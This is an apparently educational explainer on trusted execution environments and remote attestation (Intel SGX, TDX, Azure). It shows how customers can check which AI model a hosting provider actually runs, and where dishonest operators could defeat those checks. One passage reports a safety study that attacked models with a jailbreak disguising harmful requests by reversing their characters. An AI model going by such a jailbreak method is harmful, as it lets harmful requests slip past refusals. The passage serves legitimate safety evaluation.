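# Trusted execution environments: how hardware attests which code ran an AI model

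## Why users cannot see which model a provider runs, and what a TEE adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operating system and administrators should be unable to read or change the code and data inside. Many TEEs can also produce a signed statement of which program they have loaded that users can check remotely. This is called remote attestation. Phones have long used TEEs to protect fingerprints and payment keys. Some companies that host AI models now use TEEs to give customers evidence of which software is answering them.

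A customer might pay for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters whose weights Meta published in 2024. The customer's program sends requests over a network to the provider, the company that runs the model, through an interface called an API, and gets text back. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes. The provider could have quantized them, storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits to use only a half or a quarter of the memory. It could also have passed the request to the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, which fits in about 140 gigabytes. Any of these would return a fluent paragraph, and for an easy question quite possibly the same one. The reply usually includes a model name, but that doesn't show which model ran. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on checking hosted models, notes that the provider controls that field and can fill it with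 whatever name the customer asked for.

The obvious motive for serving a smaller model than the one advertised is money, since the smaller model needs fewer chips per request and the customer's bill stays the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might covertly swap the advertised model for a cheaper and weaker one, a practice known as model substitution. A provider can also save money by serving the same model with 4-bit weights in place of the 16-bit reference, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats as a form of cheating. A provider short of capacity at a busy hour may send the overflow to a compressed copy. *Ventor-QTest* lists a similar case, in which a router or a mixed pool of machines mostly serves something close to the advertised configuration and occasionally something quite different. *Auditing Black-Box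 LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also includes providers who alter a model's behaviour maliciously.

A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model has little evidence to check. Honest providers choose their own temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), penalise repetition and put default instructions ahead of the user's message, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore counts a range of output distributions as honest service. A dishonest provider can also divert only some requests to another model, such as one in ten, and no single response would reveal the swap. A determined provider could try to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

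Sampling many responses can show that a provider's output differs from the original model's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models produced output statistically different from that of Meta's reference weights. But quantization, fine-tuning or a watermark could cause such a difference, and the test does not identify the cause.

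### Who bears the cost

The best evidence on harm comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a rather disreputable group of resellers it calls shadow APIs. These resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the makers do not sell, and do not document where the requests go. The researchers identified 17 such services whose addresses appear in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. They then examined 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's responses to set questions with those of known models. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked most like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

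An ordinary customer can get much worse answers through a reseller. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. If researchers use such a reseller and publish the results under the name "Gemini-2.5-flash", others may be unable to reproduce them.

Safety testers who use a reseller can misjudge a model in either direction. On one benchmark of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemini-2.5-flash with a method that disguises a request by reversing its characters. The official endpoint scored 0.90 for harmfulness (higher is worse) and the resellers' endpoints about 0.67, so a tester using a reseller would have judged the model safer than it is. With GPT-5-mini and a different attack, one reseller's score was double the official one, though both were tiny (0.04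 against 0.02).

These results do not prove what the resellers were running, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. All three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, whose medical scores had collapsed, still matched Gemini-2.5-flash in the fingerprint test. Something was badly wrong with them, but tests from the outside could not establish what. Three grey-market resellers are also too few and too unusual to show much about how often established providers substitute models. The study does establish that people rely on named models for important purposes and have no way to check that they are getting them.

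### The tools that attestation combines

Remote attestation lets the customer examine evidence about the machine that produced the text, without having to infer anything from the text itself. This evidence relies on a few older tools from cryptography and computer security.

A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. The US standards institute, NIST, specifies one such function, SHA-256, in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a digest that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same digest, so a matching digest is very good evidence of a matching file, even when the file is hundreds of gigabytes long.

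A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration that a TEE has loaded. If a provider edits the line of its server program that selects the model, then loads the edited program, the measurement changes. The person checking compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement the declared code would produce.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies a scheme in which only the holder of a private key can sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. If a processor signs the digest 2cf24dba…, a customer can confirm that the holder of that processor's key signed exactly that digest. This works only if the private key stays secret, which is a problem here because the key that signs attestations (the attestation key) sits in a machine controlled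 by the party whose honesty is in doubt.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device, and a certificate chain links several certificates. For example, a chip maker's main key signs a certificate for a factory key, and the factory key signs a certificate for the key inside one processor. A customer who already has the chip maker's public key can check each signature in the chain and conclude that the processor is genuine, without having heard of that processor before.

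Each chain of measurements starts from a root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines these as highly reliable components that perform critical security functions and that everyone else has to trust. For example, when a computer starts up in stages, code in read-only memory can measure the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), which then measures the operating system's kernel. The read-only code is a root of trust because nothing measures it, and if it is faulty, every later measurement is suspect.

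NIST defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For a model server inside a TEE, this would include the processor, its firmware, the server program and any operating system that shares the TEE. It should exclude the cloud company's own management software. A flaw in any part of the TCB can break the security guarantee, so engineers try to keep the TCB small.

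### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has published a general description of how these tools fit together. The document, *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a medical record. With a hosted model, the attester is the machine with the TEE and the relying party is the customer. The verifier might be a service that the chip maker runs, or a program on the customer's own computer.

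The verifier also needs information from an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, typically with a certificate for a key that exists only inside the hardware. The reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect. If the model provider supplies them and nobody else has examined the code behind them, the customer learns only that the provider is running whatever it said it was running.

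Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester sends the raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its own choosing. A suspicious customer will probably prefer the background-check model, or will act as both verifier and relying party, which the architecture allows.

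The same document gives a machine learning example in which the seller checks the buyer's machine. A manufacturer wants to keep its model secret from the customers who buy its devices, so it releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed attestation. A customer who wants to know which model is answering needs to check the seller's machine instead, and the protocol works equally well in that direction.

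### What a TEE does

The TEEs relevant here provide two separate services, isolation and attestation. Isolation keeps outsiders from accessing the code and data inside. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. This is meant to protect the program even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Attestation lets outsiders learn what is inside. The processor signs a document, called a quote, that contains the TEE's measurements and a field that the software inside can fill.

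Most of the commercial interest has been in isolation, because hospitals and banks want to use other people's computers without exposing their records. Showing which model gave an answer requires attestation, but attestation cannot be trusted without isolation. If the operator (whoever controls the physical machine) could read the attestation key, they could sign a quote for any program. If they could write to the TEE's memory, they could alter the declared program after it was attested, and the quote would no longer describe what was running.

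Chip makers arrived at this combination by stages:

- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that computer makers began to fit in the early 2000s, can store and sign measurements, but other components have to take those measurements and feed them in.
- Arm's TrustZone, which dates from about the same time, divides a processor into a normal world and a secure one, and became the usual basis for TEEs in phones.
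- Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reached the market in 2015 and let an ordinary application place part of itself in an enclave, a TEE that holds a single program or a piece of one.
- AMD, with SEV-SNP, and Intel, with TDX, later extended the protection to confidential virtual machines, TEEs that each hold a whole virtual machine with its operating system.
- In 2023 NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its H100, the first GPU to offer it, and so brought the chips that do most of the work in a large language model inside the boundary.

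### The claim in four parts

People who sell and recommend these systems say a valid attestation shows that the code that ran was the declared code. That statement combines four claims, and a relying party who wants to know where an answer came from needs all of them to hold.

1. The hardware is genuine.
2. The TEE loaded the expected code.
3. Nobody changed the code while it ran.
4. That code produced this answer.

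The certificate chain supports the claim that the hardware is genuine. Software can imitate everything a real processor does except sign with a key that the chip maker has certified. An attacker who extracts such a key from one real chip can use it to sign fake quotes that look valid.

Comparing the measurement with the reference value shows whether the TEE loaded the expected code. The comparison is exact, but it covers only what the TEE's designers chose to measure. A server program that reads its model weights from a disk after starting up has the same measurement whichever weights it reads, so a match doesn't show which model is running unless something also hashes the weights.

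The measurement typically describes the program as it was loaded, and often no later measurement is available. Trusting that the program has not changed since then depends on isolation, which depends on the whole TCB being free of exploitable flaws. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the server program itself to take over code that had passed every check.

The link from code to answer is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a provider owns two machines. One runs the declared model in a TEE and produces a valid quote for anyone who asks. The other runs a cheaper model and answers the customers. Every statement in the quote is true, but the quote describes a machine that didn't produce the customers' answers. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off one machine's evidence as another's. The reply needs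 a similar link to the attested program. For example, the program can put its own public key in the quote, and the customer can check that the reply came over a connection that only the holder of the matching private key could have set up.

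## How Intel SGX measures a program and signs the result

An SGX enclave holds a single program and no operating system, so its attestation is fairly easy to follow from end to end. Intel's newer TDX also uses much of the machinery that signs SGX quotes.

### Loading and measuring an enclave

The operating system loads the enclave, even though SGX treats the operating system as a possible attacker. This is safe because the processor keeps its own record of what goes in. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, a long outside analysis of the first version of SGX, describe the four processor instructions that build and measure an enclave:

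1. ECREATE starts the enclave and a SHA-256 hash, and adds the enclave's size to the hash.
2. EADD copies in one page (4,096 bytes) of code or data. It adds to the hash the page's position in the enclave and whether the program may read, write or execute it.
3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of a page's contents to the hash, along with their position. Covering a whole page takes 16 of these instructions.
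4. EINIT finishes the hash and lets the program run. After that, the processor refuses any further EADD or EEXTEND for the enclave.

The finished 32-byte hash is the enclave's measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. If a dishonest operating system loads the wrong code, swaps two pages or makes a code page writable, MRENCLAVE changes. The operating system can also choose where in memory to put the enclave, but this doesn't affect the hash, because each page's position is recorded relative to the start of the enclave.

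EADD records where a page goes but not what it contains. If a developer's build skips EEXTEND for some page, whoever loads the enclave can fill that page with anything and still get the expected MRENCLAVE. Costan and Devadas were surprised that Intel separated the two instructions, and guessed that hashing a whole page at once would have held up the processor for too long. They expected few problems in practice, because ordinary build tools can easily tell which pages need measuring. Still, anyone who reviews an enclave before publishing its reference value should check that the build measures all the code.

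### A two-page example

The real hash is too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows how the running value builds up. Suppose an enclave has one page of code and one page of data, and each instruction supplies one number. The running value starts at 0. At each step, the processor multiplies it by 347, adds the new number and keeps the last four digits. For page permissions, reading counts as 4, writing as 2 and executing as 1.

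| Instruction | Number added | Running value | Running value with one byte of code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECREATE | 8192 (size in bytes) | 8192 | 8192 |
| EADD, code page | 5 (position 0, read and execute) | 2629 | 2629 |
| EEXTEND, code page | 72 (contents), or 73 after the change | 2335 | 2336 |
| EADD, data page | 4102 (position 4096, read and write) | 4347 | 4694 |
| EEXTEND, data page | 19 (contents) | 8428 | 8837 |
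| EINIT | none | 8428 (final) | 8837 (final) |

A verifier who expects 8428 and receives 8837 rejects the enclave. An attacker could defeat this toy hash by also changing the data page's number from 19 to 9610, which brings the result back to 8428, but nobody knows how to find such a change for SHA-256.

In real SGX, the hash of an enclave with two fully measured pages covers 163 blocks of 64 bytes: one for ECREATE, one for each of the two EADDs, and five for each of the 32 EEXTENDs. Changing one byte of code alters one of those blocks and produces a completely different 32-byte hash.

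### MRSIGNER and why it proves less

Every enclave also comes with a certificate in which its author signs the expected MRENCLAVE with a private key. EINIT checks the signature and does not start the enclave if the signed value differs from the one the processor has just computed. It then stores a second value, MRSIGNER, which is a hash of the author's public key.

MRSIGNER exists mainly to make updates easier. Every new version of a program has a new MRENCLAVE, so a verifier that checks for an exact value needs a new reference value each time. The verifier can instead check MRSIGNER and a product number that the program's author assigns, according to the manual for Intel's attestation library (Intel, 2025). A hospital that writes and signs its own enclaves might reasonably choose this option.

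Checking only the signer and product number is a poor choice for a customer who suspects the provider, because the provider may hold the signing key. The provider could sign one enclave that serves the advertised model and another that serves a cheaper one, and give both the same product number. Both would pass the check, so the customer would learn only that the provider had approved the program. To confirm which program is running, the customer has to check MRENCLAVE.

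At first, a developer also needed Intel's approval, because EINIT would start most enclaves only with a token from a launch enclave that Intel supplied. Costan and Devadas objected that this could let Intel favor some software companies over others. A later feature, Flexible Launch Control, lets a machine's owner use a different launch enclave, and Intel requires it for the newer attestation system described below.

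### From a report to a quote

A program running in an enclave uses the EREPORT instruction to request evidence about itself. The processor writes a report containing MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the product number, the security versions of the enclave and the processor, and settings such as whether debugging is on. The program can't change these values, but it can add 64 bytes of its own, called the report data. For example, it might hash a public key together with a nonce (a random number the verifier has just chosen) and put the result there.

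The processor attaches a message authentication code to the enclave's report. This is a short tag that only the holder of a particular secret key can compute or check. Another enclave on the same machine can obtain that key, but a remote customer can't. Intel therefore supplies a quoting enclave, which checks reports locally and signs them so that people outside the machine can verify them. Costan and Devadas explain that the signature scheme was too complex to build into the hardware.

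The processor derives the tag's key from a secret in the chip and from the quoting enclave's own measurement, so no other enclave can get the same key. The quoting enclave recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the report came from the same processor, and the quoting enclave signs it with the attestation key to produce the quote.

The customer now needs a reason to trust the attestation key. The quoting enclave generates this key, then obtains a report about itself with a hash of the public half in the report data. It passes the report to another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, which *SRAS* (2024) compares to a local certificate authority. This second enclave signs the report with a provisioning certification key (PCK), derived from secrets that Intel fused into the processor at the factory. Intel publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

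The chain starts with Intel's root key, which signs an intermediate certificate. That certificate's key signs the PCK certificate. The PCK signs the quoting enclave's report, which contains the hash of the attestation key. The attestation key signs the report about the customer's enclave.

The PCK depends on the security version of the processor's firmware as well as on the chip, so a verifier can also learn from the certificate which updates the machine has. Intel can issue these certificates because it keeps a copy of one of the fused secrets, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*. The customer has to trust Intel to guard its copies, because anyone who stole one could in principle work out the PCK and certify a false attestation key.

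### The verifier's checks

Besides the quote, the verifier needs signed data from Intel. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) lists this data as certificates, revocation lists, current patch levels and the identity of the genuine quoting enclave. It also notes that the verifier must get Intel's root key from a secure source. An operator who could supply the root key along with the quote could forge the whole chain.

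With those in hand, a verifier can proceed in this order:

1. Follow the certificates from the PCK up to Intel's root. Reject the quote if any of them has expired or appears on a revocation list.
2. Check the PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's report. Confirm that the report describes Intel's own quoting enclave, in a version Intel still accepts, and that it contains the hash of the attestation key.
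3. Check the attestation key's signature on the quote.
4. Compare the machine's security versions with Intel's list to find its TCB status.
5. Check that the debug flag is off. If it is on, a debugger can read the enclave's memory.
6. Compare MRENCLAVE with the reference value, or MRSIGNER and the product number with the expected ones. Require a minimum security version for the enclave, so that the operator can't run an old release with a known hole.
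7. Check the report data. If they include the verifier's fresh nonce, the operator can't be replaying an old quote.

Intel's library handles roughly the first four steps and leaves the rest to the program that calls it. If a customer's program makes no further checks after the library reports success, the customer knows only that some enclave is running on a genuine SGX machine, and the provider could have written that enclave to do anything.

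The TCB status can take several values:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the security updates that Intel currently requires |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine is up to date, but the enclave's own code needs a defence against a known flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the updates, but someone may need to change its settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The enclave's code needs a defence and the machine's settings may need changing |
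| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a security update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks an update and its settings may need changing |
| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn its trust in the key or the machine |

A machine with the status Revoked should not be trusted, but for most of the other values the relying party must decide whether to trust the machine. It might tolerate an OutOfDate machine for a day or two to give an honest operator time to install a patch. But a dishonest operator might deliberately not install the patch, so as to exploit the flaw.

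A machine can also keep the UpToDate label for a while after Intel publishes a fix it lacks, because Intel allows a grace period before declaring unpatched machines out of date. A strict verifier can ask the library for the date up to which the machine has every required fix, and set its own cut-off. Old hardware is a separate risk, because Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* warns that the company may not evaluate processors past the end of their servicing life. No status will show that someone has extracted an attestation key from a chip until Intel finds out and revokes the key.

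### From Intel's online service to local certificates

The original SGX attestation instead used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) at the last stage. In this group signature scheme, each processor has its own signing key, but all the keys in a group share one public key. A valid signature shows that some member of the group signed, without showing which. This suited home computers, whose owners might not want every website to recognise their processor.

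To check an EPID quote, the relying party sent it to an online service that Intel ran. Using the service for production software required a commercial licence. Cloud companies and other large customers disliked having to involve Intel in each check, and Intel reports that they consistently asked to build their own attestation services.

Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the system that uses PCK certificates. DCAP uses ECDSA, a standard type of digital signature. A cloud company can download the certificates and revocation lists in bulk, keep them in a local caching service that Intel designed, and verify quotes without contacting Intel each time. Intel still issues and signs all of this data, so verifiers still have to trust Intel. They also have to check the data's dates, because the cache's operator could otherwise supply an old revocation list that omits a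 recently revoked machine.

DCAP lacks EPID's anonymity because every quote a quoting enclave produces on a given machine carries the same identifier. This matters little for a hosted model, since the customer wants to know about the provider's machine and the provider has no obvious right to hide it.

Intel dropped EPID from its main server line with the third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, codenamed Ice Lake, which support only DCAP. According to its *End of Life Announcement*, Intel restricted the development version of the EPID service from September 29, 2024. It shut down the whole service on April 2, 2025, so SGX attestation instructions that require registering with it are obsolete.

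Intel planned to withdraw versions 2 and 3 of the interface that DCAP uses to download certificates on October 31, 2025, but later postponed the withdrawal to April 30, 2026, as a company moderator announced on its forum (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*). The withdrawal affects programs that fetch certificates through the old versions, but not the way quotes work.

### Keeping the code unchanged after launch

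MRENCLAVE describes the program only as it was loaded. After that, SGX protects the program mainly with access checks inside the processor. Enclaves occupy a reserved part of memory, and the processor blocks ordinary programs, the operating system and devices such as network cards from accessing it. The processor also records which enclave owns each page, so one enclave can't read another's. Outside software can enter an enclave only at points that the enclave's author fixed in advance. When an interruption forces the processor to leave an enclave, the processor saves the program's working state in the enclave's own memory and wipes the registers before the operating system takes over.

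These checks don't help once data leave the processor for the memory chips, where someone with the right equipment can read or alter the data on the wires. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how early SGX handled this. A dedicated unit encrypted the data on its way to memory and kept an integrity tree, a hierarchy of check values and counters that ends in a small root inside the processor. If an attacker copied an encrypted piece of memory and put it back an hour later, the old data would decrypt correctly, but the counters would have changed and the processor would detect the replay.

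Each additional level of the tree covered eight times as much memory, but also took up memory and added another value to fetch and check. Protected memory on these machines reached only 256 megabytes. That was enough for handling keys or matching a fingerprint, but developers then began to put whole applications into enclaves, and cloud companies wanted to run many enclaves at once.

For the Ice Lake servers, Intel dropped the tree and used plain AES-XTS encryption. Protected memory rose 2,000-fold to 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte on a machine with two, according to Intel.

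Johnson and colleagues at Intel acknowledge that this traded security for performance. The tree had also blocked some software attacks, which Intel then had to stop in other ways. In one, malicious software makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, then uses the unprotected address to change an enclave's data. The new design marks each line of memory with a bit that shows whether an enclave wrote it. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Firmware also checks for duplicate addresses within the protected region when the machine starts.

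Nothing in the design protects against physical attacks as well as the tree did. Intel (2026) describes two modes for current servers. Logical integrity mode relies on the ownership bit, and cryptographic integrity mode adds a short check value to each 64-byte line. The table compares them with the original design, as Johnson and colleagues describe it.

| Protection | Early SGX with integrity tree | Server, logical integrity | Server, cryptographic integrity |
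|---|---|---|---|
| Against software: secrecy, integrity, replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Against physical attack: secrecy | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Against physical attack: integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Against physical attack: replay | Yes | No | No |

AES-XTS keeps memory only partly secret because, under a given key, it always encrypts the same 16 bytes at the same address to the same ciphertext. Seeing the ciphertext once reveals little, but an attacker who watches it over time can build a dictionary of values and notice when one recurs. Intel has credited researchers with reporting two physical attacks on encrypted memory, WireTap and Battering RAM.

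This matters for hosted models because the provider whose honesty is in doubt may own the machine and have unlimited time with it. The verifier can find out which design the machine uses, since Intel's library labels the older memory protection "standard" and the server version "scalable". A relying party could refuse the scalable version, but that would rule out the large-memory servers.

### Why SGX alone does not suit large models

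256 megabytes of protected memory was too little to run a large language model in an enclave. Current servers can hold a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 140 gigabytes take up about a quarter of the protected memory available to one processor. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would fit in a two-processor machine with some room left.

But providers run such models on GPUs, and SGX protects only the CPU. The processor keeps devices out of enclave memory, so an enclave that uses a GPU has to pass data through ordinary memory, where the operator can read or change it. Encrypting the data would not solve this, because an ordinary GPU can only work on decrypted data. The quote also does not cover what the GPU is running. A provider could attest an enclave that forwards prompts to the GPU and returns the answers, as declared, while the GPU ran the 70-billion-parameter model instead of the 405-billion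 one.

Running the model on the CPU inside the enclave would avoid this, but would be far too slow for most commercial services. A typical model server is also awkward to fit into an enclave, because it is built to run on a full Linux system, including the kernel drivers that control the GPUs. Enclave code has only the privileges of an ordinary application, and the operating system must stay outside.

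## Intel TDX: measuring a whole virtual machine

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine (VM), including its operating system. A VM is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical server usually runs many of them. Intel calls a VM protected by TDX a trust domain (TD). A provider can put an existing model server into a TD, along with its Linux system and GPU drivers, without rewriting it for the TEE. Microsoft made its current TDX machines generally available on Azure, its cloud service, in February 2026. According to simranparkhe (2026), in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*, customers' applications need no code changes.

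Limited enclave memory was once another reason to choose virtual machines over SGX enclaves, but two-processor SGX servers can now protect more memory than these Azure machines, which have up to 512 GiB.

GPUs are probably the strongest reason to protect a whole virtual machine. Laminator, an earlier system for attesting machine learning, needed the whole computation to stay inside one SGX enclave. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M* that large language models can't run this way at a reasonable speed. Once the kernel is inside the protected region, its GPU driver can check the GPU's attestation and encrypt the data it sends to the GPU.

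### The TDX module and what the hypervisor can still do

The hypervisor, the program that runs a server's VMs, can normally read all their memory. TDX puts another program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and each protected VM, called a trust domain (TD). Intel writes and signs this module. When the server's owner installs it, a loader checks Intel's signature, records the module's measurement and version in hardware registers, and places the module in a reserved range of memory.

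The hypervisor has to go through the module to create and run a TD, as Intel (2025) sets out in its specification:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to create a TD and assigns it an encryption key by number. It never sees the key itself.
2. The hypervisor supplies the first pages of memory. The module copies them in, measures them and keeps the tables that map the TD's private memory.
3. The module closes the measurement, and the hypervisor can start the TD.
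4. Whenever an outside event interrupts the TD, the module saves the processor's state in protected memory and loads artificial values before the hypervisor takes over.

The hypervisor still decides when each TD runs and how much memory it gets, so it can starve a TD of resources or shut it down. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running clusters of confidential VMs, therefore lists denial of service among the attacks it does not address. This matters little to a customer who wants to know which model is answering, because a service that has been shut down can't give false answers.

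The hypervisor's control over inputs matters more. A TD exchanges data with disks and networks through shared memory, which the hypervisor can read and change. Unless the machine has an extension called TDX Connect, the software in the TD has to protect this data itself with cryptography. A dishonest operator could therefore attach a disk with a different model's weights, and the server program would load them unless it checked them first.

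### MRTD and the runtime registers

MRTD is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash that the TDX module computes while the hypervisor builds the TD. The procedure closely follows the one for SGX, and the builder can again include a page without hashing its contents. This is safe only if code in the TD wipes the page before using it.

MRTD usually covers very little of what the TD runs. The first pages typically hold some blank working space and the virtual firmware, which is the small program that starts the VM. The kernel, the server program and the model are loaded later, so two TDs that serve different models can have the same MRTD.

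Each TD also has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, to record what it loads later. Each holds 48 bytes and starts at zero. Software in the TD can't set a register to a value of its choice, but can extend it with the digest of whatever it is about to load:

new value = SHA-384(old value || digest)

The module joins the two 48-byte strings end to end (shown by the sign ||) and then hashes all 96 bytes. According to the Linux kernel (2025) documentation, from version 6.16 a program can extend a register by writing 48 bytes to a special file. The corresponding file for MRTD is read-only.

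Suppose the firmware measures a kernel with digest K and starts it. The kernel then measures a container image (a program packaged with the libraries it needs) with digest C. If both use the same register, it goes through two steps:

- After the kernel: R1 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes || K)
- After the container image: R2 = SHA-384(R1 || C)

Readers can check this by hand with the toy hash from the SGX example, which multiplies the old value by 347, adds the new digest and keeps the last four digits. In this example, the kernel's digest is 4127 and the declared container's is 9036.

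| Digests, in the order the TD records them | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (4127), declared container (9036) | 4127 | 1105 |
| Declared container (9036), kernel (4127) | 9036 | 9619 |
| Kernel (4127), a different container (3350) | 4127 | 5419 |

The order matters because each program has to measure the next one before starting it. If the firmware started a malicious kernel without measuring it, that kernel could extend the register with 4127 and 9036 to produce the expected 1105, and then run any container. The verifier therefore has to check MRTD first, to make sure the firmware is a version that measures the kernel.

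Once the kernel has measured a malicious container, the container can't erase that measurement and can only add more digests after it. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to choose those digests so that the final value matches one that a harmless container would have produced.

### Replaying the event log

A verifier who receives only a register's final value can check it against one expected value, but can't tell which measurement caused a mismatch. The TD therefore usually keeps an event log, which lists each thing it measured, in order, with its digest. The verifier starts with a value of zero, repeats every extension in the log and compares the result with the register value in the signed quote.

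The log needs no signature. Suppose the operator ran the different container from the table and then edited the log to show 9036 instead of 3350. The replay would end at 1105, but the quote would show 5419, and the verifier would reject the log.

If the values match, the verifier can compare each digest in the log with its reference value. Intel points out that a verifier can also check a single setting this way, without predicting the register's full value. For example, it can check that Secure Boot was on, which means the firmware would start only a kernel with an accepted signature.

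Some registers are easier to predict than others. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS packed an Ubuntu kernel, its start-up files and its command line into one file and booted it in a TD on Google Cloud. It then compared the values it expected from the event log with those in the quote. RTMR1 matched exactly. The firm did not predict RTMR0, because events during start-up made it harder to reproduce. RTMR2 stayed at zero, which is normal without a separate bootloader but also means that it holds no record of any later program.

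### From the TD report to a signed quote

Software in the TD requests evidence by giving the module its report data. It gets back a TD report, which includes these fields:

| Field | What it describes | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | The TDX module | The loader |
| ATTRIBUTES | The TD's settings, including whether the host may debug it | The hypervisor, when it creates the TD |
| MRTD | The TD's initial contents | The TDX module |
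| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | What the TD recorded after it started | Software in the TD |
| SERVTD_HASH | Any helper TDs attached to this one | The TDX module |
| REPORTDATA | A nonce, a public key or other data | Software in the TD |

The rest works much as it does for SGX, except that the hypervisor carries the report to a quoting enclave outside the TD. The hypervisor can withhold the report, but if it changes the report, the quoting enclave's check will fail. On some newer platforms, a quoting TD can replace the enclave, and a separate hardware security engine certifies the quoting TD's key.

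The verifier should also check SERVTD_HASH, because the hypervisor can attach a service TD to another TD without that TD's approval. The service TD can then read or change some of the other TD's control data. Intel currently supports only one type of service TD, which handles moving a running TD to another machine.

Intel's design also lets the operator update the TDX module while TDs keep running. After an update, MRSEAM still describes the module that was in place when the TD started on that machine, and the report gives only a version number for the new one. Intel assumes that every such update makes the module more secure.

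Even the original MRSEAM is hard to check independently. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from its source code and got the same measurement as Intel's signed copy. In April 2025 it found no tools to do the same for the TDX module, so it had to trust someone else's reference value.

### What the larger unit costs

An SGX enclave can leave the operating system out of the TCB, but a TD's TCB includes the operating system, its drivers, its system services and anyone who can log in as an administrator. Any of them could interfere with the model server, and the quote might not change.

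Suppose a provider boots the declared kernel and container and obtains a valid quote. An employee then logs in to the TD and starts a server program for a cheaper model. MRTD cannot change after launch, and the runtime registers stay the same unless something in the TD measures the new program. If nothing does, a new quote would contain the same measurements. To rule this out, someone has to examine the declared software and confirm that it either prevents such logins or measures every program before running it.

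Linux has a feature for the second of these, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files before the system reads or runs them. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes kernel changes that let IMA record these hashes in a runtime register. A policy determines what IMA records. One built-in policy covers every program that runs and any file that the administrator's account opens for reading. A server program running under an ordinary account could therefore read a file of model weights without leaving a record, so a provider would need a custom policy to cover the weights.

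Asad and colleagues describe a different method, in which software in the TD blocks any container whose digest is not on a signed list. The verifier can check this software once and doesn't need a new reference value for every container. But if the provider holds the key that signs the list, it can add a container for the cheaper model. The customer would then be in much the same position as one who checks only MRSIGNER in SGX.

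### How Azure and Google Cloud change the chain

Cloud companies normally supply the first software that runs in a customer's TD. On Azure this includes a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software that runs inside the TD with more privileges than the operating system. The paravisor lets Azure run operating systems that haven't been fully adapted for confidential VMs. It also provides a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of the TPM chip. Software extends the vTPM's registers in the same way as Intel's registers.

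Azure's evidence therefore has two parts. According to Microsoft, the hardware report covers the paravisor and firmware, and a vTPM quote covers the operating system. The report data field in the hardware report contains a hash of other data, including the public key for checking the vTPM's quotes. A verifier checks the hardware quote and that hash, uses the key to check the vTPM's quote, then replays the event log and compares the result with the vTPM's registers. Because Azure uses the report data field for this hash, a customer's nonce goes into a 64-byte field within the hashed data.

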